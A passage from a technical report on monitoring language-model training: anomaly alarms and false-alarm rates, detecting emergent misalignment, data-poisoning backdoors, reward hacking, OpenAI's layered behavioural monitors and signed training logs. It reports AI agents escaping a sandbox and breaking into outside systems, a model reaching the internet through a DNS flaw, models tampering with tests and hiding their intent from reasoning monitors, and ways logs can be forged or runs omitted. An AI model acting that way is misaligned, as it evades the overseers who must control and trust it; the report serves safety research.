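At OPEN-1B's batch sizes, this window would run from about step 800 to step 1,480. Seven checkpoints would fall in the window if they were saved every 100 steps, one if they were saved every 1,000 steps, and none if they were saved every 5,000 steps. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports a narrower window in one of its experiments, between steps 1,400 and 1,500.

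Because the new ability remains, comparing widely spaced checkpoints, such as steps 0 and 5,000, can show that induction heads formed, but not when, how quickly, or what else changed at the time. A temporary problem between those steps could leave no trace. Induction heads form early, so saving checkpoints more often at the start of training would help and would add few checkpoints. Another option is to measure the loss on a small batch of repeated random sequences about every 50 steps.

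Knowing exactly when the change happened may still not explain it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that the training examples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over the run. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the window.

Induction heads form abruptly and their formation affects the loss, but it is a sign of successful learning. A monitor that flags every sudden change as a fault would raise a false alarm when they form.

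### False alarms from repeated tests

An alarm that checks every step can give a false alarm at any step. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a value exceeds the average by more than three standard deviations with a probability of 0.00135, so an alarm set at that limit produces about 1,350 false alarms over a million steps. With a limit of five standard deviations, the expected number is about 0.3.

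Real noise often has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution. A standard model of such noise is Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. With the same standard deviation, the expected numbers of false alarms are:

| Limit | Normal noise, per million steps | Heavy-tailed noise, per million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 1,350 | 5,900 |
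| 5 standard deviations | 0.3 | 660 |

Raising the limit from three to five standard deviations removes almost all false alarms when the noise is normally distributed, but only about nine in ten under this heavy-tailed noise.

Gradient norms can have even heavier tails. After warmup, OPEN-1B's norm had a median of 0.128, and 95% of values were below 0.226. A normal distribution with these two values would have a standard deviation of about 0.06. It would almost never produce a norm above 1.0, which is more than 14 standard deviations above the median, yet the run had about 130 of them. The five-sigma limit would be about 0.43. Between 0.16% and 1% of steps exceeded it, so this rule would have raised between 130 and 800 alarms in a run that ended well. A limit that follows the recent average would avoid alarms from slow drift, but not from isolated jumps.

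Kumar and colleagues tested whether gradient norms are normally distributed. Between steps 500 and 635 they were not, and had a longer tail of high values. Between steps 3,050 and 3,185 the test narrowly failed to reject normality (p = 0.051). But a window of about 135 steps provides almost no evidence about values that should occur once in a million.

Which of two runs looks worse can depend on whether the rule counts sudden jumps or large absolute values. In *CAST*, the run with 422 relative spikes exceeded a norm of 1 on only 25 steps, while another run had 6 relative spikes but exceeded that norm on 194 steps.

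Whether a sound run raises any false alarms may matter more than how many it raises. With normal noise and a five-sigma limit, the chance of at least one false alarm in a million steps is 1 − e^(−0.29), or about 25%. With ten independent signals, it is about 94%. A developer who adds signals therefore needs to raise the limits or accept that nearly every sound run will raise a false alarm.

Requiring two high values in a row sharply reduces false alarms but misses every one-step event. If the noise is independent from step to step, a three-sigma rule that needs two high values fires by chance about twice in a million steps, compared with 1,350 times for a rule that needs only one. However, the noise is often not independent, because a stretch of difficult text can raise the loss for many steps.

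Even a median-based rule, like the spike score in *K2-V2*, doesn't make extreme values less common. The most reliable way to find the false-alarm rate is to run the alarm on many healthy training runs and count how often it goes off.

### A test on failed and healthy runs

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses real training logs. Its benchmark, TEA LEAVES, mainly tests whether language models can forecast the rest of a training curve from its beginning, but another experiment tests whether any monitor can warn of a failure.

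The researchers found 358 runs whose logs showed a failure, meaning that the KL divergence exploded, the reward collapsed, the loss jumped and never recovered, or a value became invalid. They drew 100 of the runs that had enough data before the failure and matched each with two healthy runs (200 in total) from the same source and with the same kind of metric.

Each monitor checked a run at up to four points between 10% and 90% of its planned length. Each check could use all the data logged up to that point but none from later, and failed runs were checked only before the failure. A monitor could raise at most one alarm per run. The researchers set each monitor's threshold on runs from other sources, aiming for one false alarm per five healthy runs.

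In the table, lead time is the median time from alarm to failure among the failures caught. It and the last two columns are percentages of a run's planned length:

| Monitor | Failures caught | Lead time | Saved per failed run | Lost per healthy run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss spike | 17% | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| Gradient norm | 30% | 17% | 11% | 16% |
| Logistic regression | 35% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Boosted trees | 41% | 60% | 20% | 17% |
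| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 6% | 4% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 8% | 7% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 9% | 7% | 15% |

The boosted trees are many small decision rules fitted to statistics of the training curves. The three language models also received the run's settings, description and code, but none did better than the trees.

The loss rule did no better than chance. It caught 17% of the failures (95% confidence interval 10% to 25%), while flagging one run in five at random would catch about 20%. If its false-alarm rate was the intended 20%, an alarm had a likelihood ratio of 0.85. The ratio was 1.5 for the gradient rule and about 2 for the boosted trees.

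The loss rule might do better if it ran continuously, because with at most four visits, a spike that begins after the last visit can't raise an alarm before the failure. But an alarm at that point would often come too late to count as a warning.

A simple limit on KL divergence caught 51% of the failures, more than the boosted trees did. The researchers left it out of the comparison because they had used KL divergence to label 38 of the 100 failures, so for those runs the alarm and the label relied on the same measurement.

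The 60% lead time of the boosted trees should also be compared with chance. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), which studies alarms while a model writes a response, compares each monitor with random alarms that have the same false-alarm rate. A random alarm can come long before a failure by luck. The trees predicted whether a run would fail at any later point, so they may have identified kinds of run that often fail, which would still be useful, rather than early signs of an approaching failure.

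A second experiment measured directly how warning signs fade with distance. Each monitor saw a stretch covering 10% of the run, which ended 2%, 5% or 10% of the planned length before the failure. The score is the chance that the monitor ranks a failing run above a healthy one, so guessing gives 0.50:

| Monitor | 2% before failure | 5% before | 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
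| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| LC-PFN, a curve-fitting program | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The evidence was mostly in the recent part of the log. Two percent before the failure, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.73 to 0.74 when given the latest 10% of the run, but only 0.53 to 0.56 when given the first 10% or the settings alone. The kind of failure also mattered, as the boosted trees predicted explosions in KL divergence no better than chance more than 10% ahead.

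Zhao and colleagues also read the reasons given for 90 alarms. The reasons mentioned the run's settings for 77% of the false alarms and 50% of the correct early ones. They mentioned the shape of the curve and the gradient norm more often for the correct early alarms.

Sparse logging also made it harder to forecast curves, the researchers' main task. Community runs had about 7 logged points for each 2% of training, compared with 59 in the curated runs, and every forecasting method lost most of its skill on them. To find out why, the researchers thinned the curated logs to the same density and added similar noise. Even a curve fitted with knowledge of the outcome then lost accuracy equal to 95% of the gap between the two groups. When a log was already dense, however, giving the strongest language models averages over each 0.2% of the run instead of each 2% made little difference.

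Other attempts at early warning have also produced short leads. In fine-tuning experiments by Nghiem and colleagues, the model became dangerous and the alarm based on trait directions went off in 24 runs, with a median lead of zero steps. Four alarms came before the checkpoint where the model first became dangerous, 16 came at that checkpoint, and four came later. Since the researchers measured every 10 steps, a lead of less than 10 steps would have appeared as zero.

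### How many alarms are true

In the TEA LEAVES experiment, a third of the runs failed, so about half of the boosted trees' alarms were true. In practice failures may be much rarer. Suppose that 5% of runs fail. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 fail and 950 are healthy, and a false-alarm rate of 20% produces 190 false alarms:

| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
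| Loss spike | 8.5 | 190 | 4% |
| Gradient norm | 15 | 190 | 7% |
| Boosted trees | 20.5 | 190 | 10% |

Even with the best monitor, nine alarms in ten would be false. For half of its alarms to be true, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 2% while still catching the same share of failures. A stricter threshold would lower the false-alarm rate but also catch fewer failures.

Stopping a run at every alarm would waste far more computation than it saved. Over the same 1,000 runs, the boosted trees would save the equivalent of 10 full runs (50 × 0.20) but cut short healthy runs worth about 160 full runs (950 × 0.17). The savings would match the losses only if about 46% of runs failed. It is better to use such an alarm to start an inspection, since an engineer can resume a healthy run from its last checkpoint.

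The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence. The boosted trees would miss 29.5 of the 50 failures and raise no alarm on 760 healthy runs, so 3.7% of the runs without an alarm would fail, compared with 5% of all runs. With the loss rule, 5.2% of the runs without an alarm would fail. These figures cover only failures that eventually became visible in the training log, so they mostly concern whether optimisation is stable.

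## Whether these signals detect harmful behaviour

The failed runs in TEA LEAVES went wrong in ways that eventually show up in a training log. But a model can also learn exactly what its data or rewards teach it, with stable optimisation and sound hardware throughout, and still not behave as its developers intended. A training signal is evidence of such a fault only if it differs from what it would be if the model were learning something harmless.

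### A gradient peak in emergent misalignment

The most promising evidence comes from emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behaviour beyond the narrow topic of the training data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues studied it in 2025 with rank-1 LoRA, the smallest form of the fine-tuning method that trains added matrices. The added matrix is

ΔW = b aᵀ

where a and b are single vectors. For an input x, the layer's output changes by b(a·x), so every change lies along the one direction b. In a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, this method trains 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

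According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper on sudden changes in learning and in chemistry, Turner and colleagues found that models of several families and sizes abruptly learned directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. The change was visible both in the trained weights and in measurements of misalignment. The paper also reports that Arnold and Lörch (2025) later found that the gradient norm peaked well before the model's behaviour changed. They regard the peak as an early warning.

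Researchers don't yet agree on what the gradient peak marks. An alarm at the peak would come too late if the model becomes misaligned at that point, but engineers could stop the run in time if its behaviour changes later. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* takes the second view and says that an abrupt change at the peak and nowhere else would refute it.

An engineer who didn't know the outcome would have trouble recognising the peak as a sign of harm. The gradient norm is a length, so it doesn't show which direction the weights are moving. A model that quickly learns a polite tone could produce the same curve as one that quickly learns malice. Abrupt changes also occur in healthy training, such as when induction heads form.

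Rank-1 training probably makes the peak easier to see, too, because one new direction can dominate the gradient when there are so few trainable parameters. Suppose that in ordinary fine-tuning, the part of the gradient responsible for misalignment grows in norm from 0.05 to 0.2, while the rest, at right angles to it, stays at 0.5. The global norm rises from 0.50 to 0.54, which would not trigger an alarm set for tenfold jumps, or even one set for doublings.

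The missing measurement is how often the same peak appears in harmless fine-tuning. If it appeared in nine in ten harmful runs and six in ten harmless ones, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5. Nghiem and colleagues ran this kind of control for drift and found that harmless fine-tuning can also cause a lot of it. Their best results came from directions built to represent particular traits, much like persona vectors. The gradient norm lacks this information about traits.

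### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means adding text to a training set to change what the model learns. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much text it takes to plant a backdoor. The researchers, mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text.

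The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. To test for it, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (e raised to the mean loss per token) of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack did not succeed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

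The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, of which the 250 poisoned documents made up about 420,000, or 0.00016%. It was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, yet the same number of poisoned documents was enough. Whether the poisoning worked therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

These findings rest on text that the models generated, and the test requires knowing the trigger. They don't show how the loss or the gradient norm changed when a poisoned document came up in training. A rough calculation for a run like OPEN-1B's suggests that the effect on the loss could be small. An average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, about 0.036% of a batch of 4.7 million. If every one of those tokens had a loss 10 nats above normal, the mean loss of the batch would rise by 0.0036 nats. With the noise assumed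 in the earlier example of a spike detector, that is a z-score of about 0.6, below the detector's threshold of 5.

The gradient is harder to estimate because a strange document can have a far larger gradient than an ordinary one. But the web contains many garbled pages, and a jump caused by one of them would look much the same.

Ordinary tests of the finished model can miss a backdoor as well. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Whether the backdoor worked again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and it scored about as well on standard benchmarks as a model trained on clean data. A good benchmark score is therefore about as likely with a backdoor of this kind as without one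 (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

The experiments cover simple behaviours. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that released models normally go through, and more complex behaviour may need more poisoned data. Their results show that a model can have a backdoor and still behave normally on ordinary prompts, but not how common such backdoors are.

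### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning (RL), undesired behaviour can come from the scoring program rather than the data. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) defines reward hacking as earning high rewards through behaviour that the designers did not intend. For example, a model may subvert the tests meant to check its code.

In the earlier group of eight responses, two earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0. If one of the two solves the programming problem and the other tampers with the tests, both have an advantage of +1.73, so the update reinforces them equally. If tampering is easier than solving the problem, the model may soon tamper in most of its responses. Its average reward would then rise and its entropy may well fall, as both do in a good run.

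A sudden jump in reward may be worth investigating, but it can also happen when a model discovers a legitimate method. A second score that isn't used in training is more informative. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, this second score, called the gold score, fell while the proxy reward kept rising, so the problem was visible only in the gold score. For programming, the second score could come from tests that the model can't access.

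OpenAI found that the model's reasoning could also expose reward hacking. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language, before they answer. In OpenAI's models, this text often contained explicit statements of intent to cheat, and a second language model that read it could flag the cheating. People could hardly check for this by hand because the code under review can run to more than 10,000 lines.

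But a model's reasoning becomes less reliable evidence if developers train against it. When OpenAI penalised models for thoughts about cheating, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. The company therefore recommends against training the chain of thought to look good. A monitor that reads reasoning provides strong evidence only while dishonest reasoning looks different from honest reasoning.

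### What the training objective leaves out

Backdoors and reward hacks both occur because what developers want affects the training objective only through the data and the scores. The pretraining loss is −log p(correct token), where "correct" means only that the token came next in the training text. Random tokens after a trigger are therefore as correct as a sentence from an encyclopedia. In RL, the objective is the average score that a program assigns, whether or not the developers would agree with that score. If the data or scores are wrong, a lower loss or a higher reward can mean that the model has become better at something the developers don't want.

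Suppose a pretraining text contains "yes" and "no" as single tokens, and a copy of it has the two swapped everywhere. If a model trained on the original answers "no" when asked whether a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, its counterpart trained on the copy answers "yes".

If the second model starts from the same random weights as the first, but with the weights for those two tokens also swapped, the two models do the same arithmetic at every step with the two labels exchanged. Their losses, gradient norms, attention entropies and output entropies are identical throughout training. Since both sets of starting weights were equally likely, any given log has the same probability under either text. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, no matter how often the software samples or how many such signals it records.

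In fine-tuning, loss can differ between harmful and harmless data because the starting model already assigns more probability to some answers than others. A model that has learned to give careful medical answers will at first have a higher loss on reckless ones. The logged loss can therefore carry some information about behaviour, but a high starting loss also occurs with a new language or an unusual format.

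A monitor can't separate harmful learning from harmless learning without information about which behaviour is harmful. People can supply this information as labelled examples, test questions with known good answers, or instructions to a reviewer.

### How OpenAI monitors behaviour during training

OpenAI expanded this kind of monitoring after its agents escaped from an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in that evaluation.

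OpenAI published guidelines for RL training on 29 September. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that, under these guidelines, developers should first clean up the training tasks so that hacks don't earn rewards, and adjust the scoring programs to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. They should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this recognition blocks further work. Developers should also use live monitoring that can alert a person and pause a run, and store the agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can later edit.

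A month later, OpenAI described the monitoring system itself. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* gives its four layers:

| Layer | What it examines |
|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity |
| 1. Reviewer model | Recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools |
| 2. Investigating agent | The wider context, including full transcripts and the purpose of the task |
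| 3. Automated investigation | Transcripts together with network logs and other records from outside the conversation |

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a layer's activations h as its input. In its simplest form it computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + c)))

and raises a flag if p exceeds a limit. Developers fit the vector w and the constant c to examples that someone has labelled as concerning or harmless. The probe may read the same activations as a measurement of effective rank, but the labels give it information about which behaviour is unwanted.

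The layers help with the problem of rare events. Suppose that 10 of a million stretches of activity are harmful, and that each layer passes on 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. After the first layer, 9 harmful stretches remain among about 10,000 false alarms. After the second, about 8 remain among 100 false alarms, and after the third, about 7 remain with one false alarm. These illustrative figures assume that the layers' errors are independent. Two language models may well misjudge the same case, so the real gain is probably smaller.

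Probes may also miss kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from their examples, and OpenAI is still assessing how well the probes detect these. To catch some of what they miss, it sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. A single missed event therefore has a 5% chance of being reviewed, but if the probes miss 50 events, there is a 92% chance that the reviewer sees at least one.

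Frontier RL runs, which train the most capable models, skip the probes. Their activity goes straight to the reviewer, which checks each agent at the end of a turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Infrequent checks matter less here than in a log of gradient norms, where a one-step spike between two logged values is lost, because an unauthorised action stays in the transcript and a later check can still find it. The delay still matters if the action does harm before that check.

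Behavioural monitoring takes far more computation than logging the loss. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described an earlier version of the monitoring that ran classifiers at every generated token. OpenAI estimated then that this added about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI reports that when it replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident, the system's monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox. In the real incident, the break-in at Hugging Face came more than 30 hours after the agents first left the sandbox. The replay is weak evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI had strengthened the system in response to the same incident. According to Diario TI, nobody has published an independent check of the replay.

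The second result is stronger because nobody knew the outcome in advance. During a training run in September, a model reached the internet through a flaw in the handling of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The incident halted training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Still, one success doesn't give a detection rate, since any events the monitors missed would not be counted.

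OpenAI also tries to keep monitoring from teaching models to hide. If a training sample sets off a misalignment monitor, its reward doesn't change and it stays in the training data. Under the September guidelines, scoring programs should still penalise hacks, but they can't see the chain of thought, so a model loses reward only for what it does.

By 18 November, OpenAI required evidence about a model's behaviour before moving ahead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before each new stage and stronger requirements for evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. During training, the company also tests how reliably monitors can detect a model's unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. It does not yet rely fully on alignment to prevent harm at this stage, and depends more heavily on sandboxes and monitoring.

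Outside organisations will examine some of this evidence under agreements that OpenAI signed with four of them in November, which the blogger thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One, Apollo Research, will receive training checkpoints, training data and records of interventions in training, and will assess, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Another, Goodfire, will study models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Its work could show whether internal measurements detect undesired learning more reliably than a gradient peak does.

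### How far developers can rely on behavioural monitoring

AISI's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Effective monitoring should detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. Training signals could count as "other available evidence", but the definition emphasises what the system does.

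According to the primer, many of the methods are new, and researchers poorly understand their effectiveness and limits. *Monitoring Monitorability* proposes ways to test them and reports that monitors that read a model's reasoning outperform those given only its actions. It also found that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor and that current frontier models are generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

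The newest evidence from AISI is less favourable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make monitoring possible while testing frontier models before release, and reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A detection rate measured on one model may therefore overstate the rate for its successor, so developers will need to measure it again for each new model.

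## How measurements are signed and checked

An outsider who receives a training log needs some assurance that its numbers are the ones the software measured. A digital signature can show that nobody has changed a record since it was signed with a particular key. Further checks are needed to show that the record describes the real training run, and most of them repeat part of the computation or prove mathematically that it was done correctly.

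### From a training step to a signed record

Signed logs rely on two standard tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a 256-bit number, called its digest. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same digest. To sign a record, the signer computes a signature from it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing one requires the private key.

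OPEN-1B's gradient norm rose to 6.88 at step 43,737. If the training software had signed that measurement, the record might have looked like this (the digests are invented and shortened):

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Run and attempt | open-1b, attempt 1 | Separates this run from other runs and from repeated stretches |
| Record number | 43,737 | Exposes gaps |
| Step | 43,737 | Places the value in training |
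| Signal | Gradient norm, before clipping | Defines the value |
| Value | 6.88 | The measurement |
| Digest of the weights | 9f3c…a1 | Ties the value to one state of the model |
| Digest of the previous record | 51be…07 | Links the records |
| Signature | c804…e2 | Ties the record to a key |

To make record n, the software combines its fields with the digest of the record before it, computes a new digest, and signs that:

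dₙ = SHA-256(fieldsₙ, dₙ₋₁)

sₙ = Sign(private key, dₙ)

The next record contains dₙ, the one after it contains dₙ₊₁, and so on. This forms a hash chain, in which every digest depends on all earlier records.

Signing adds almost no work. Computing the digest of the weights is the slow part, so a log could include it only at checkpoints to save time. Measurements logged between checkpoints would then be less firmly tied to a particular state of the model.

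When training goes back to a checkpoint, the step numbers repeat but the record numbers keep rising, so one chain could hold all the attempts that the K2 Team made from step 200,500 of its largest model.

### What breaks when someone changes the log

Suppose someone changes 6.88 to a more ordinary 0.13. The record's digest changes, so it no longer matches the old signature or the link from record 43,738. The forger can't repair either without the private key.

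A developer who holds the key can repair both. The developer signs the changed record, puts its new digest into the next record, signs that one, and continues through the remaining 37,220 records. A computer could do this within seconds, and the new chain would be valid. A hash chain therefore protects against tampering by its own author only if someone else already holds a later digest from it.

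| Change | What exposes it | When it goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a value | The signature and the next record's link | The forger has the key, and no outsider holds a later digest |
| Deleting a record from the middle | The next record's link and the gap in the numbers | As above |
| Deleting the most recent records | Nothing in the chain itself | The verifier doesn't know how many records to expect |
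| Inserting an old record again | Its number and its link | The forger has the key, and no outsider holds a later digest |
| Presenting last month's chain as current | A missing or outdated nonce | The verifier sent no nonce |

A nonce is a random number that the verifier sends with a request. The signer must return it in a signed reply, together with the latest digest and the number of records so far. A reply from last month can't contain a number that the verifier chose today. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) requires the party checking freshness to supply the nonce, because a signer who picked it could have prepared the reply earlier. The nonce proves freshness only to that party, so an auditor who arrives a year later needs other evidence, such as a timestamp from an independent service.

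Developers can give outsiders a digest regularly without revealing the log. The usual method is a Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs until only one, the root, is left. For four records with digests h₁ to h₄:

h₁₂ = SHA-256(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = SHA-256(h₃, h₄)

root = SHA-256(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The developer can later prove that record 3 was in the tree by showing the record along with h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier recomputes the root and compares it with the one received earlier. The number of extra digests grows very slowly with the size of the log. A log with one record for each of OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps requires 17 extra digests, or 544 bytes.

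If a developer sent a regulator a root every 1,000 steps, the developer could rewrite at most the last 1,000 records. But the regulator would learn nothing about a run for which the developer never sent a root. Tsyrulnikov makes the same point about public logs of signed receipts, which can't detect a receipt that nobody submitted.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a general architecture for such checks in 2023 as RFC 9334. Tsyrulnikov explains its roles for a model that answers requests. In training, they could look like this:

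- The attester is the system that makes statements about itself, here the training cluster.
- Evidence is what the attester signs, such as the measurements and a report of the software it runs.
- The verifier is an organisation, perhaps an audit firm, that compares the evidence with reference values such as the digest of the approved training software.
- The relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. This could be a regulator, an insurer or a customer.
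- The endorser, usually the chip manufacturer, vouches for the attester's hardware.

Because of this division of work, a regulator doesn't need to know how to check a GPU's certificate. But measurements of health are harder to verify than a digest of the software, which either matches the approved digest or doesn't. A gradient norm has no such reference value, so the verifier would need a range that separates sound runs from faulty ones, and few known ranges carry over from one model to another.

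### Tying the key to known code

If the private key is in an ordinary file, the developer can sign any number with it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. It is a protected area of a processor that can prove which code it runs and keep a key secret from the machine's owner.

The proof starts with a secret that the manufacturer builds into the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA GPUs, describes the steps. The GPU starts from code that nobody can change, which loads and authenticates the next piece of firmware. It then derives its attestation key from the secret and measurements of the firmware, so different measurements produce a different key. The GPU uses this key to sign a report that identifies its firmware and driver. A chain of certificates connects the key to the manufacturer.

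This report doesn't identify the training program. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a design that goes further. Keys from the CPU and GPU sign a session key and a record of the software that the machine loads when it starts. The session key then signs any code or data that the machine loads for training. An auditor with complete logs of the software and data can check them against these signatures.

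The key that signs the measurements must be part of the same chain of trust. Otherwise, an attacker could pair a genuine report about approved software with a key the software never used. To prevent this, the protected program can create the key itself and have the hardware include the public half in its signed report.

The overhead of a TEE depends on which processor it is in. Most TEEs are in CPUs, where running all of a large model's training is often impractical, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026). The paper's design keeps the weights, the optimiser and the checking code inside a protected CPU, and leaves the heavy gradient computation to an unprotected GPU. The CPU then recomputes randomly chosen parts of the GPU's work. Some recent accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, have a protected mode of their own. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) call TEEs fast in *Infrastructure for Verifiable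 AI*, but they measured the overhead of mathematical proofs, not of training in a protected GPU.

Physical attacks have weakened the guarantee that trusted execution environments (TEEs) offer, because a developer who owns the machine can open it. TEEs also require trust in the manufacturer. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, see this as an obstacle to international agreements, because only a few companies make the chips.

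### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature on the sample record proves that the value 6.88 for step 43,737 was signed with a particular key and that the record hasn't changed since, but it doesn't prove that the gradient norm was 6.88.

Tsyrulnikov sorts signed claims by how an outsider could confirm them, and the same classes fit a training record. The digest of the weights is "externally corroborable", because anyone who has the checkpoint can recompute it. The identity of the logging program is "attestation-corroborable", because an outsider can confirm it from the hardware's report. The gradient norm is "self-asserted", because an outsider has to rely on the value the program reported.

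A program running inside a TEE can log a useless number by mistake. The gradient monitor that updates its average before the comparison, and so can never raise an alarm, would pass attestation because the hardware would correctly confirm that the flawed code ran. A program could also be written to invent the values, and attestation would reveal this only if the verifier had examined the code and knew what it did.

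Leaving out whole runs may be an easier way to cheat. The earlier alarm goes off in 80% of faulty runs and 10% of sound ones, so a single run without an alarm is useful evidence of soundness, with a likelihood ratio (faulty to sound) of about 0.22. Suppose a developer makes ten independent runs and shows only one that had no alarm. If all ten are faulty, the probability that at least one has no alarm is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If all ten are sound, it is almost certain that at least one has no alarm. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.89, so the log is weak evidence even though its signature is genuine.

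Signing also can't show that a model is healthy, even when the measured value is genuine. Tsyrulnikov similarly cautions that a signed digest of a model identifies its files but doesn't show that the model is correct, unbiased or safe.

### The internet drafts of 2026

In 2026, several people published Internet-Drafts proposing formats for signed statements about AI. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the IETF, not standards. A draft is valid for at most six months unless a new version replaces it.

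*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes a way for an AI agent to prove which model it runs before another system grants it access. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) covers a model's history from its training data to its answers. Tsyrulnikov's narrower draft defines a receipt for one answer.

| Draft | What it signs about training | Expiry date |
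|---|---|---|
| Messous, February | The dataset's name, the region the data came from and a privacy setting | August 2026 |
| Sharif, March | A Merkle root of the training text and a digest of the final weights | October 2026 |
| Tsyrulnikov, July | Nothing | January 2027 |

Sharif's draft comes closest to covering training. The developer computes a digest of every document and combines them into a Merkle root. In the draft's example of 15 million documents, proving that one belongs to the collection would take 24 digests. A second signed record contains the digest of the final weights and refers to the first.

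The two records contain nothing about the training itself, such as losses, gradient norms or intermediate checkpoints, so only the developer's statement links the text to the weights. The developer could have trained on extra or different documents and signed the same two records.

The Merkle root also doesn't show that the text is clean. If the text included the 250 poisoned documents that sufficed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the root would cover them too. Sharif adds a field for the result of a search for poisoned data, and in the example the search flagged no documents. How strong this evidence is depends on how many poisoned documents the search would normally find.

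None of the three drafts signs measurements from individual training steps. Fields's proposal, which the next section examines, was meant to do so.

### Repeating part of the run

Someone else can check a self-asserted value if they can repeat the training step. A verifier who has a checkpoint, the optimiser's state, the code and the next batches can train up to the following checkpoint and compare the weights. The rerun also recomputes the loss and gradient norm, which the verifier can compare with the signed log. Repeating 250 of OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps would take about 0.3% of the original computation.

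Two machines that work correctly usually get slightly different results, which complicates the comparison. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. On a GPU, the order of additions depends on the order in which thousands of parallel threads finish.

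One solution is to fix the order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed the training of a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%, mainly because of the attention layers' backward pass. ByteDance's figure was less than 0.01%, so the slowdown depends heavily on the setup. Fixing the order is harder when training splits each layer's matrices across several GPUs, because the settings that do so cut the speed of communication between the GPUs by 64% to 89%. A verifier with another type of chip might still get different results.

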